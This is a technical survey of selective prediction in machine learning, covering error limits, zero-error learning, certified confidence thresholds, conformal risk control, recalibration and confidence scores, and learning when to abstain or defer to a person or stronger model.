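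The right limit depends on the population as well as the two costs. Suppose 90% of cases have a chance of error spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. With an abstention cost of 0.2, selective risk is now about 5.3%. A 10% limit would have no effect, since the system could answer every case, including those with nearly a 50% chance of error, and have an error rate of 7.5%.

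*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves a similar result for a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions. The equivalent penalty for a wrong answer depends on the limit and the mix of questions, even if the model's chance of answering each question correctly stays the same. When that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a 2% limit is equivalent to gaining 1 point for a right answer and losing 4 for a wrong one. A penalty of 49 points would meet the limit for any mix of questions, but here it would cut coverage from 20% to 2%.

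An error limit implies how bad an abstention is relative to an error, and a team can work this out from how often its least certain answers are wrong. Under the 20% limit in the table, those answers are wrong 40% of the time, so the limit treats five abstentions as being as bad as two errors. If the team would rather abstain five times than make two errors, the limit is too loose.

Some error limits can be met only by abstaining on many cases. At best, a system abstains only on cases it would have got wrong. If its error rate without abstention is μ and the limit is α, Kotte shows that it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. For example, a 72-billion-parameter language model had an average loss of 0.24 when picking out names in news text, so it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to bring the loss down to 0.10. A system usually has to abstain on more than the minimum,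 because with any real score it also abstains on some cases it would have got right. In the table's population, the minimum for a 20% limit is 6.25%, but the system has to abstain on 20%.

### Allowing no errors at all

The strictest error limit is zero. To meet it, El-Yaniv and Wiener start with a set of candidate rules and keep every rule that fits all the training labels. The system predicts only where all the remaining rules agree. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of the candidates, the true rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous prediction can't be wrong.

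Suppose a machine part fails at or above some unknown temperature, and any temperature could be the threshold. In tests, the hottest part that survived was at 81 degrees and the coolest that failed was at 86. Every threshold that fits these results predicts survival at 81 degrees or below and failure at 86 or above. The system abstains between those temperatures because the remaining thresholds disagree there. Another test at 83 degrees would narrow the gap whatever its result.

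The gap soon becomes small. A new part falls into it only if it would be the hottest survivor or the coolest failure among all the parts, including itself. At most two parts can meet that condition. After n tests on randomly chosen parts, the new part is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the system abstains is at most 2/(n + 1). With 999 tests, that is 0.2%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. If a method answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, the rule it contradicts might be the true one. They also proved that, for a finite set of |F| rules and m training cases, coverage is at least

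$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 rules, 5,000 cases and δ = 0.01, this guarantees 98.5% coverage. With 10,000 rules it guarantees nothing. Ordinary learning is much less demanding, because the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of rules. In the worst case the difference is real. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a problem in which coverage is as low as their bound suggests, up to constant factors.

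When the set of candidate rules is infinite, coverage can be zero no matter how much training data there is. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the cases lie on two curved arcs that bulge towards each other, and the candidate rules are all the straight lines that could separate two classes. The lines that fit the data agree only inside polygons whose corners are training cases. Each polygon touches its arc only at the corners, so a new case on the arc almost never lands inside. El-Yaniv and Wiener did, however, obtain a coverage guarantee for cases drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

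The rule is easy to apply to linear classifiers. The system adds the new case to the training set, once labelled positive and once labelled negative, and abstains if a line can separate the classes both times.

A single wrong label can make this method fail. If someone records a failure at 70 degrees by mistake, no threshold fits the data. With a different set of candidate rules, the mistake could eliminate the true rule and leave several false ones that agree.

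Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore chose a weaker goal for noisy labels, that of doing as well as the best candidate rule on the cases the system answers. The learner keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and predicts only where they all agree. Under a condition on the noise, the share of cases it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The guarantee is only relative to the best rule, so if 10% of labels are random mistakes, about 10% of the answers will still disagree with the labels even though the rules agree with each other.

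### What a confidence threshold costs in examples

Most users want something between ordinary learning and a ban on errors. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studied a scoring rule proposed for testing language models. The rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, so answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least t. Compared with a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses K = 1/(1 − t) points, which is 4 points at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9.

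Jiang asked how many examples a learner needs to get close to a perfect score, and how much the option to abstain reduces that number. The results cover yes-or-no questions without label noise, in the worst case over all populations and all true rules in the set.

Abstaining gives no gain when t is at most 1/2, because the learner could guess by coin flip instead. A coin flip loses K/2 points on average, which is then no more than the 1 point lost by abstaining. Chow's rule has the same limit for two classes with known probabilities, and Jiang's theorem extends this limit to a learner that has only examples.

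The gain is the loss of the best learner that always answers, divided by the loss of the best learner that can abstain. Above t = 1/2, it depends on the set of rules. The table gives the approximate points lost per question after a large number n of examples, ignoring constant factors.

| Candidate rules | Points lost with abstention | Gain from abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1/n | proportional to K |
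| Any pattern of answers to N unrelated questions | N/n | exactly K/2 |
| One of p features gives the answer, for large p | K log p / (n log K) | proportional to log K |
| Linear classifiers in d ≥ 2 dimensions | (d + 1)K/n | at most a constant |

When questions are unrelated, the training data gives no information about new ones. Guessing loses K/2 points on average and abstaining loses 1, so the gain from abstaining, measured as the ratio of these losses, is 1 at t = 0.5, 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9. With thresholds, the only doubtful cases are in the gap, and abstaining on all of them loses few points.

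Abstention helps much less when there is a default answer with many possible exceptions. Each unseen case probably follows the default, but any could be an exception. A learner that abstains on all of them gives up many right answers to avoid a few errors. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions can produce this pattern, which is also why their coverage can fall to zero when errors are forbidden.

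Raising t from 0.75 to 0.9 therefore takes roughly two and a half times as many examples for linear classifiers, but no extra examples for thresholds on a line. This is a worst-case result, so it can't be used to predict how much a particular model will gain on ordinary data.

### Guaranteeing a limit for a trained model

In practice, a team usually has a trained model and a confidence score, and needs a threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit. A threshold that just meets the limit on some labelled cases may have done so by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv described an algorithm that accounts for this. The user chooses a limit r* and a small probability δ of failing to meet it.

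1. Take m labelled cases that played no part in training, and sort them by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case as a trial threshold. Count the n cases that it accepts and the e errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate of the accepted cases.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one. Keep halving the range in this way until there have been log₂ m trials, rounded up.

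The bound is the value of b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. The algorithm divides δ by the number of trials because each trial is another chance to see few errors by luck.

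Suppose m is 5,000 and δ is 0.001, so there are 13 trials. If a threshold accepts 500 cases and the model predicts all of them correctly, the bound is still about 1.9%. Certifying a 1% limit would take 943 accepted cases with no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ = 0.001 and used about 25,000 labelled ImageNet photographs to set the thresholds and a similar number to test them. The table gives test results for two networks from that period.

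| Error limit | VGG-16 coverage | ResNet-50 coverage | ResNet-50 error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 43% | 49% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 82% | 87% | 19.6% |

Their best-known result used an easier standard, which counts a prediction as right if the true label is among the network's top five guesses. With a 2% error limit, ResNet-50 answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. These coverage figures are now dated, but the algorithm works with any classifier.

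The search does not always find a threshold that meets the limit. If the score ranks cases badly, the bound the search returns may be well above r*, so the user has to check it. The published proof sketch also has a gap, because it treats the thresholds as fixed, while the search uses the labels to choose each new one.

Kotte's procedure avoids this problem by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so it doesn't need to divide δ by the number of thresholds.

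### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead bounds the expected loss on the next case. It assumes that the labelled cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but last year's payments and this year's may not be.

The method chooses the least strict threshold θ for which

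$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on labelled case i and can't exceed 1. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. Suppose the loss is 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it is right or abstains. With α = 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on 999 labelled cases.

This guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk in two ways. First, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, the expectation is over both the labelled sample and the new case. One team's sample could therefore leave it with a true rate of 7%, if other samples would have led to lower rates. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is meant to hold for all but a fraction δ of samples. Second, the conformal limit in this example applies to wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system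 doesn't answer. If the system answers only 400 of the 999 labelled cases and gets 49 of them wrong, its selective risk is 12%.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) controls selective risk by using another loss, which is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for an abstention. This is Chow's loss with a penalty of α for abstaining, and its average is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. Limiting selective risk to α therefore requires only that the system's average loss be no higher than that of a system that always abstains. The same fact undermines Kotte's formula.

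The original method doesn't work with this loss because it needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Here, the loss on a correct answer rises from 0 to α when the system starts to abstain on it. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without this condition the guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This repair does not work for selective risk. It gives every right answer a loss of α, the same as an abstention, while every wrong answer still has a loss of 1. The average loss therefore cannot fall below α, and the allowance for the next case pushes it above α, so no threshold passes.

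Angelopoulos instead measures how far the chosen threshold moves when someone removes one labelled case. If K is the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking, the expected loss can exceed α by at most

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

With 999 labelled cases, α = 5% and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.95 percentage points, averaged over all cases, including abstentions. To get the excess in selective risk, a user has to divide this figure by the coverage, which the published bound does not do. At 50% coverage, the excess doubles to 1.9 points, so the limit is 6.9% rather than 5.95%. K tends to be small when the score ranks cases well, but if the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, removing one case can move the threshold a long way. Users also have to estimate the average of K from their data.

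Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, compute a non-negative number e for each new case instead of searching for a threshold of this kind. They construct e so that the expected value of e times the unknown loss is at most 1. If the system trusts a prediction only when e is at least 1/α, the expected loss from trusted predictions is at most α. This is because α × e is at least 1 for any trusted prediction, so its loss can't exceed α × e × loss. The construction still relies on exchangeability, although Bai and Jin also extend it to some changes in the population.

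A system can meet any limit on risk by answering almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore jointly certifies selective risk, the share of cases accepted and the value of the decisions. The measure of value subtracts a known penalty for each abstention, so only users who can specify that penalty can use it.

### Where the guarantees run out

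Kotte tested how often such methods could certify the output of language models. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. The models were open-weight, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks included answering questions and extracting names from text. Three ways of computing the bound certified 51, 72 and 80 of the combinations. In the main run, no certified combination exceeded its limit on the test data.

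Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to models whose error rates were already above the limit. A high error rate forces a system to abstain but doesn't prevent certification, and the test procedure may also contribute to the low numbers. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 cases. With 20 answers and no errors, the simplest of the three bounds on the error rate is about 27%, which is above every limit in the study. The procedure then stops, even if a looser threshold with a thousand answers would have passed.

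A change of population is a more serious problem. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from trivia questions to Google queries. Error rates exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the model answered almost nothing. One model with 7 billion parameters had an error rate of 52% on the queries it answered. A method that continually adjusted its threshold based on observed errors also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers.

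A monitor that received the right answer for every case, including those on which the system abstained, never exceeded the limit in the same transfers. Kotte proved that if a system receives the right answer only for cases it answers, no method can guarantee the limit against every possible change unless it never answers. A bank that sends the payments on which its system abstains to analysts gets some of the missing right answers from them, but it still has to find out which of the payments it handled automatically were fraudulent.

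## Scoring which cases are likely to be wrong

Every method for setting a threshold takes the confidence score as given. With a bad score, the system can still meet a limit on selective risk, but it has to abstain on many cases it would have got right.

The score always has to rank wrong predictions below right ones. In the first table of ten payments, there are 21 ways to pair a right prediction with a wrong one, and the right prediction ranks higher in 18 of them. If you calculate the threshold from costs, the score also has to be a calibrated probability.

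### What recalibration can and can't change

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often predictions with that score are right.

| Score | Cases | Right | Share right | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 360 | 90% | 40% | 10.0% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 255 | 85% | 70% | 12.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 90% | 18.3% |
| 0.82 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 21.5% |

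If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and 5 for an error, the system should answer when its chance of being right is at least 0.80. With the raw scores, it answers every case and makes 215 errors, for a total penalty of 1,075. Recalibration changes the four scores to 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, so the system abstains on the 300 cases in the last two groups. It makes 85 errors on the rest, and the total penalty falls to 725.

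Recalibration leaves the last two columns of the table unchanged because the groups stay in the same order. The same is true of any monotone recalibration, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores. Suppose that 50 of the 400 cases in the top group contain 30 of its 40 errors. Abstaining on those 50 would lower the cost to 625, but all 400 cases have the same score, so no recalibration can separate them from the other 350, and a different score is needed.

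With two classes, it matters whether the developer recalibrates the class probability or the confidence. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of fraud for one payment and a 75% chance for another. It predicts "legitimate" for the first with a confidence of 0.80 and "fraud" for the second with a confidence of 0.75. If recalibration changes the chances of fraud to 30% and 90%, the payments keep their order by chance of fraud, but their confidences become 0.70 and 0.90, which reverses their order by confidence. Recalibrating a class probability can therefore improve the ranking by confidence, much as separate cutoffs for each class did for Fumera and colleagues.

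### Three ways to recalibrate

All three methods below need labelled cases that were not used in training, because a model is usually overconfident on cases it was trained on.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. The developer collects the raw score s of each held-out case, along with whether the prediction was right, and finds the numbers A and B that make those results most probable under

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

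The system then applies the same formula to every new score. The method has only two numbers to fit, so it can work with few cases, but it will be wrong wherever the true relationship has a different shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the cases from lowest score to highest and gives each right prediction a value of 1 and each wrong one a value of 0. Whenever a group of cases has a higher value than the next group, the method merges the two and gives every case in them the average value, repeating until the values never fall. The ten payments start as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The confident mistake in case 5 merges with the three right predictions just below it, which gives 0, 0, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 1.

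Ten cases are too few for this, since a score above 0.9 does not guarantee a right answer. The merged cases also get the same score, so the system can no longer rank them against each other.

Temperature scaling is for neural networks with several classes. Such a network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The developer divides every logit z by the same number T before applying softmax:

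$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The developer picks the T that makes the held-out labels most probable. Changing T never changes which class is most probable, but a T above 1 makes the network less confident. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, for example, the top probability is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by top probability. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, and at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428. They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two cases' top probabilities cross only at isolated temperatures. But a pair can stay swapped at every temperature above the crossing, so isolated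 crossings don't imply that swaps are rare. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small.

Researchers disagree about more flexible methods such as histogram binning and vector scaling. Histogram binning gives all scores in an interval the same value, while vector scaling adjusts each class's logit separately. Rabanser listed vector scaling and a form of binning among the ways to improve a ranking. Rabanser's later paper with Papernot advises against both, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently made the ranking worse.

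### Choosing a score

The simplest confidence score for a neural network is its highest softmax probability. Two common alternatives are the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Low entropy means high confidence. The three scores can rank the same cases differently.

| Class probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
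|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.60 |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| 0.46, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.85 |

The case in the second row is the safest of the three by entropy but the riskiest by margin. If the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally serious, ranking cases by their highest class probability gives the right order, because that probability is the chance that the prediction is right. Entropy and margin can do better only when the probabilities are wrong. With two classes, all three scores give the same order.

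An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that start training from different random settings. Suppose one network gives its top class a probability of 0.95 on each of two cases. If four other networks agree on the first case but give that class only 0.40 on the second, the averages are 0.95 and 0.51. The ensemble separates two cases that the single network scored equally, but it requires training and running five networks. Rabanser avoids the extra training by saving intermediate versions of one network as it trains, and treats a prediction as less reliable if the later versions still disagree with it.

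With a language model, the developer can sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree. A variant called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" don't count as a disagreement. Agreement measures consistency, though, and a model that makes the same mistake five times out of five gets a perfect score. (Asking the model to state its confidence raises separate problems.)

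A developer can also train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. The second model can use anything known about the case, including the first model's internal features, so it can separate cases with identical softmax probabilities. Training it requires labels for whether each prediction was right. In ordinary classification, these come from comparing the predictions with the labels already in the data. But *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) points out that a text-writing task can have many correct outputs, so a mismatch with the reference text doesn't prove an error. Someone then has to judge a sample of outputs by hand.

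### How far scores fall short of a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking would place every right prediction above every wrong one, so the right ones would be accepted first. If a model is right on a share a of all cases, its accuracy under a perfect ranking is 100% up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. In the example of the ten payments, the model is right on 70% of them. Its accuracy at 80% coverage matches the ideal of 7/8, but at 50% coverage it is 80% instead of 100%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

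The paper attributes the gap to five sources:

- noise in the labels that no classifier could predict
- a classifier too weak for the task
- a score that ranks cases badly
- random variation in a finite test sample
- practical problems, such as incomplete training or a change of population

Its main theorem states that the gap is at most the sum of the first three terms, plus an allowance for sampling when the gap is measured on test data. The theorem is false as published. The term for a weak classifier is the average difference between the chance that the prediction is right and the chance that the case is positive. For any case the model labels positive, the two chances are equal. Suppose every case has a 10% chance of being positive and the model labels them all positive. The noise term is 10% and the next two terms are zero, but at 10% coverage the gap is 90 percentage points.

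The natural fix is to define excess error as how much more often the classifier errs on the accepted cases than the best possible classifier does. The theorem then holds, but the ranking term is unnecessary because noise and excess error already add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The terms are a useful list of what can go wrong, but they aren't shares of a total.

The gap is exactly the sum of the shortfall that would remain if the system ranked cases by their true chance of being right and the further loss from ranking them in some other order. If every prediction has a 70% chance of being right, no score can beat a random order, so none of the 30-point gap at 50% coverage is due to bad ranking.

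The experiments, which don't depend on the theorem, measure the gap averaged over all coverage levels. The table gives the results listed in Rabanser's thesis for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Self-adaptive training replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions.

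| Score | Small network: gap | Calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | Calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

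Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but almost none of its gap. An ensemble of five small networks lowered the gap by 0.021, and replacing the small network with a single ResNet-18 lowered it by 0.053. Moving to the much larger WideResNet-50 lowered it by only another 0.002. A stronger classifier therefore helped most here, but beyond ResNet-18 the ensemble was the more useful step. A stronger network may also rank its own errors better, so better predictions may not account for all of the 0.053. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources interact in this way.

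Distorting the images had an even larger effect. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the average gap was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 on the most heavily distorted ones.

They also tested two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowered the gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. The paper attributes this to label noise. But they picked the quarters by how far people and language models agreed, so the noisiest one probably includes questions with clear answers that models simply find hard.

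To test whether a score could be improved, the researchers trained a small second network to predict the first network's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained little over the first network's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over the plain and temperature-scaled scores. On photographs of 196 types of car, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other scores. A developer can run the same test with little compute. However, the paper compares the predictions by squared error, which also improves if the second network merely corrects overconfidence. Comparing risk-coverage curves would show whether the second network ranks cases better.

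### Training the abstention rule itself

In the methods described so far, the developer first trains a classifier and then decides when it should abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this order lets developers use standard models and training algorithms. The alternative is to build abstention into training.

Bartlett and Wegkamp did this for two classes with a known abstention cost d. The model produces a score f(x). It predicts the positive class if the score is well above zero, predicts the negative class if it is well below, and abstains in between. Choosing f to minimize the total cost of errors and abstentions directly is hard, because that cost jumps as a score crosses a threshold. They replace it with a loss made of straight lines. If y is 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and z = y f(x), the loss is

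$$\phi_d(z) = \begin{cases} 1-\frac{1-d}{d}\,z & z<0 \\ 1-z & 0\le z<1 \\ 0 & z\ge 1\end{cases}$$

This is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a family of classifiers very popular at the time, when d = 1/2. At d = 0.2, the loss rises four times as steeply on the wrong side of zero as on the right side. The loss is convex, so standard software can minimize it efficiently.

Minimizing the expected value of this loss gives Chow's rule. For a case with probability p of being positive, the expected loss is (1 − p)/d at a score of 1, 1 at a score of 0, and p/d at a score of −1. Multiplying by d gives 1 − p, d and p, which are the expected costs of predicting positive, abstaining and predicting negative. Since the expected loss is made of straight lines that meet at these three scores, the best score is one of them. The scores don't estimate p, though, so the developer has to retrain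 the model if d changes.

That result assumes that f can take any shape. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) shows what can go wrong when it can't. In a numerical version of the paper's example, cases are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Those below 1 are positive or negative at random, those between 1 and 2 are all negative, and those above 2 are all positive. The classifier can only choose a cutoff and label everything above it positive. The best cutoff is 2, and all the errors are below 1, far from the cutoff, where the classifier is most confident in its negative labels.

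Suppose each abstention incurs a loss of 0.2. A confidence threshold would first abstain on the cases near 2, which the classifier always gets right, so the best threshold is one that never abstains, with an average loss of 0.167. Choosing the cutoff and the width of the abstention zone together reduces the average loss to 0.133, by abstaining on everything below 2. A separate rule that abstains below 1 reduces it to 0.067. Cortes and colleagues therefore train two functions together, one to predict and one to decide whether to abstain.

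A classifier that estimated the true probabilities would have solved this example with Chow's rule. The failure comes from the restriction, as in the earlier results on linear classifiers and unequal costs. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* found something similar with five classes placed around a circle. The classifier's highest score was a reasonable measure of confidence when each class was a round cloud of points. When the clouds were stretched along the circle, that score failed completely, but a separately learned measure of uncertainty did not. For predicting numbers instead of classes, *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) proved that ignoring abstention while training the predictor hurts only if the family of predictors is too limited to contain the true average outcome for each case.

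SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, applies joint training to deep networks. One output makes the prediction and another decides whether to accept it. The training loss is the average loss on accepted cases, plus a penalty if coverage falls below a target. Without the penalty, the network could get a low loss by accepting only a few easy cases. A third output, used only in training, predicts every case so that the shared layers also learn from rejected cases. Each network is trained for one target coverage.

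### Abstention as a pair of cost-sensitive classifiers

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) connects abstention to Elkan's framework. With two classes, Chow's rule depends only on whether p is above d and whether it is above 1 − d. If d is 0.2, for example, p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Each comparison is an ordinary cost-sensitive problem without abstention.

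With d = 0.2, one classifier treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, which gives it a threshold of 0.2. The other does the opposite and has a threshold of 0.8. If the two classifiers agree on a label, the system predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains.

The same construction works when the two errors have different costs. In the earlier example, with a false negative at 9, a false positive at 1 and an abstention at 0.5, the system should abstain when the probability of the positive class is between about 0.056 and 0.5. A developer could build this rule from two classifiers, one trained with false negatives 17 times as costly as false positives and the other with equal costs.

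For more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class to separate that class from all others, with a threshold of 1 − d. If d is below 1/2, at most one class can have a true probability above the threshold, but imperfect classifiers sometimes accept the same case for two classes. The system answers when exactly one classifier accepts the case and abstains otherwise.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that this leads to Chow's rule with any loss that leads to the best ordinary two-class classifier. That includes losses that can't be used to estimate probabilities but are less affected by mislabelled data. In their experiments with a quarter of the training labels flipped, a version using one of these losses had the lowest cost in most settings.

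### Whether trained rules do better

In the same experiments, a plain confidence threshold failed on clean data with several classes because the network was poorly calibrated. Even after temperature scaling, the network was so overconfident that it rarely abstained, so its loss hardly changed with the penalty for abstaining, d. The threshold was fixed at 1 − d, and choosing it on held-out data might have fixed the problem. The result therefore doesn't show that the softmax probabilities ranked the cases badly.

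Rabanser's thesis compares rankings. The table gives the average gap to a perfect ranking on four image datasets, where lower is better.

| Method | Clothing | Objects | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| SelectiveNet | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Saved versions of one network | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

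SelectiveNet beat the plain threshold on three datasets and tied on the fourth, but it needed five networks, one for each target coverage. An ensemble of five networks did much better than SelectiveNet on the photographs of objects and otherwise did about as well.

The ranking of the methods changed when Rabanser trained the networks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to make it hard to tell whose data the model has seen. With moderate noise, SelectiveNet was worse than the plain threshold on all four datasets. With more noise, it was worse on two. This is partly because its five networks together had to stay within one privacy limit, so each received more noise than a single network would.

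Rabanser and Papernot also cite a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, who found the highest softmax probability hard to beat in practice. For a flexible network, this score is a sensible starting point, with a threshold set on held-out data. If it ranks cases too poorly, an ensemble is the safer next step because it doesn't tie the model to one abstention penalty or coverage. Training the rejection rule makes most sense when the classifier has to be simple, when many labels are wrong, or when it matters who will handle the rejected cases.

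### Deferring to someone who can also be wrong

An ordinary abstention rule looks only at the model's chance of error. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns how good the next decision-maker is on each kind of case. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 5, the system should pass a case on only when

$$5 \times P(\text{model wrong}\mid x) \;>\; 1 + 5 \times P(\text{person wrong}\mid x)$$

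Suppose the model has a 35% chance of being wrong about each of two payments. The bank's analyst can phone the customer about the first, so the analyst would be wrong only 2% of the time. The second is suspicious only because it resembles small payments on thousands of other accounts, which the analyst can't see, so the analyst would be wrong 45% of the time.

| Payment | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the analyst decides | Better choice |
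|---|---|---|---|
| Customer can be phoned | 1.75 | 1.10 | defer |
| Pattern across many accounts | 1.75 | 3.25 | keep |

A confidence threshold of 0.80 would send both payments to the analyst. Sending the second one adds 1.50 to the expected cost. The model should decide that case itself, even though it is hard, because the analyst is worse at it.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave a practical way to train such a rule. They add one output to the network, meaning "defer", alongside the outputs for the classes. If q is the network's softmax probability for each output, the loss on a training case in the basic version is

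$$-\log q_{\text{true class}} \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\text{person was right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term counts only when the person got the case right. With enough data and a flexible network, the class outputs become proportional to the class probabilities, and the "defer" output becomes proportional, on the same scale, to the person's chance of being right. The system defers when the "defer" output is the largest. For the second payment, the model's best class has a weight of 0.65 and "defer" has 0.55, so the system classifies the payment itself. This version ignores the analyst's fee, so it would defer some cases for which the gain is smaller than the fee.

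The method needs the person's decisions on the training cases. If analysts have only ever seen payments that an older system flagged, the bank has no evidence of how well they would judge the rest. A new analyst with different strengths also requires new data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues used the method with a fixed abstention cost in place of a real person and found that it abstained more often than the other methods, which sometimes made it perform worse.

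A model can also hand a case to another model. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it themselves and handing it to a stronger system. To create the training labels, they had each model try every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its choice matched the label.

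The choices were scored with macro F1, which gives equal weight to questions the model should solve and questions it should delegate. On maths, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to decide before answering scored 0.80. Methods that decide before answering without training scored at most 0.57. Generating one answer and using the probability of its least likely token, or word fragment, scored 0.76, and using agreement among five answers scored 0.78. The trained model's lead over agreement is small, but it used only about 151 tokens per question and didn't have to generate five solutions first. Separate error predictors also did worse than the trained model, as did small add-on modules that leave the model's weights unchanged.

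Training a model to judge its own ability can damage that ability. When Yang and colleagues used supervised training on the labels alone, the models kept on average only 34% of their maths performance and 20% of their science performance. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it. A model trained to judge itself therefore has to be tested again, because the original labels may no longer match what it can do.

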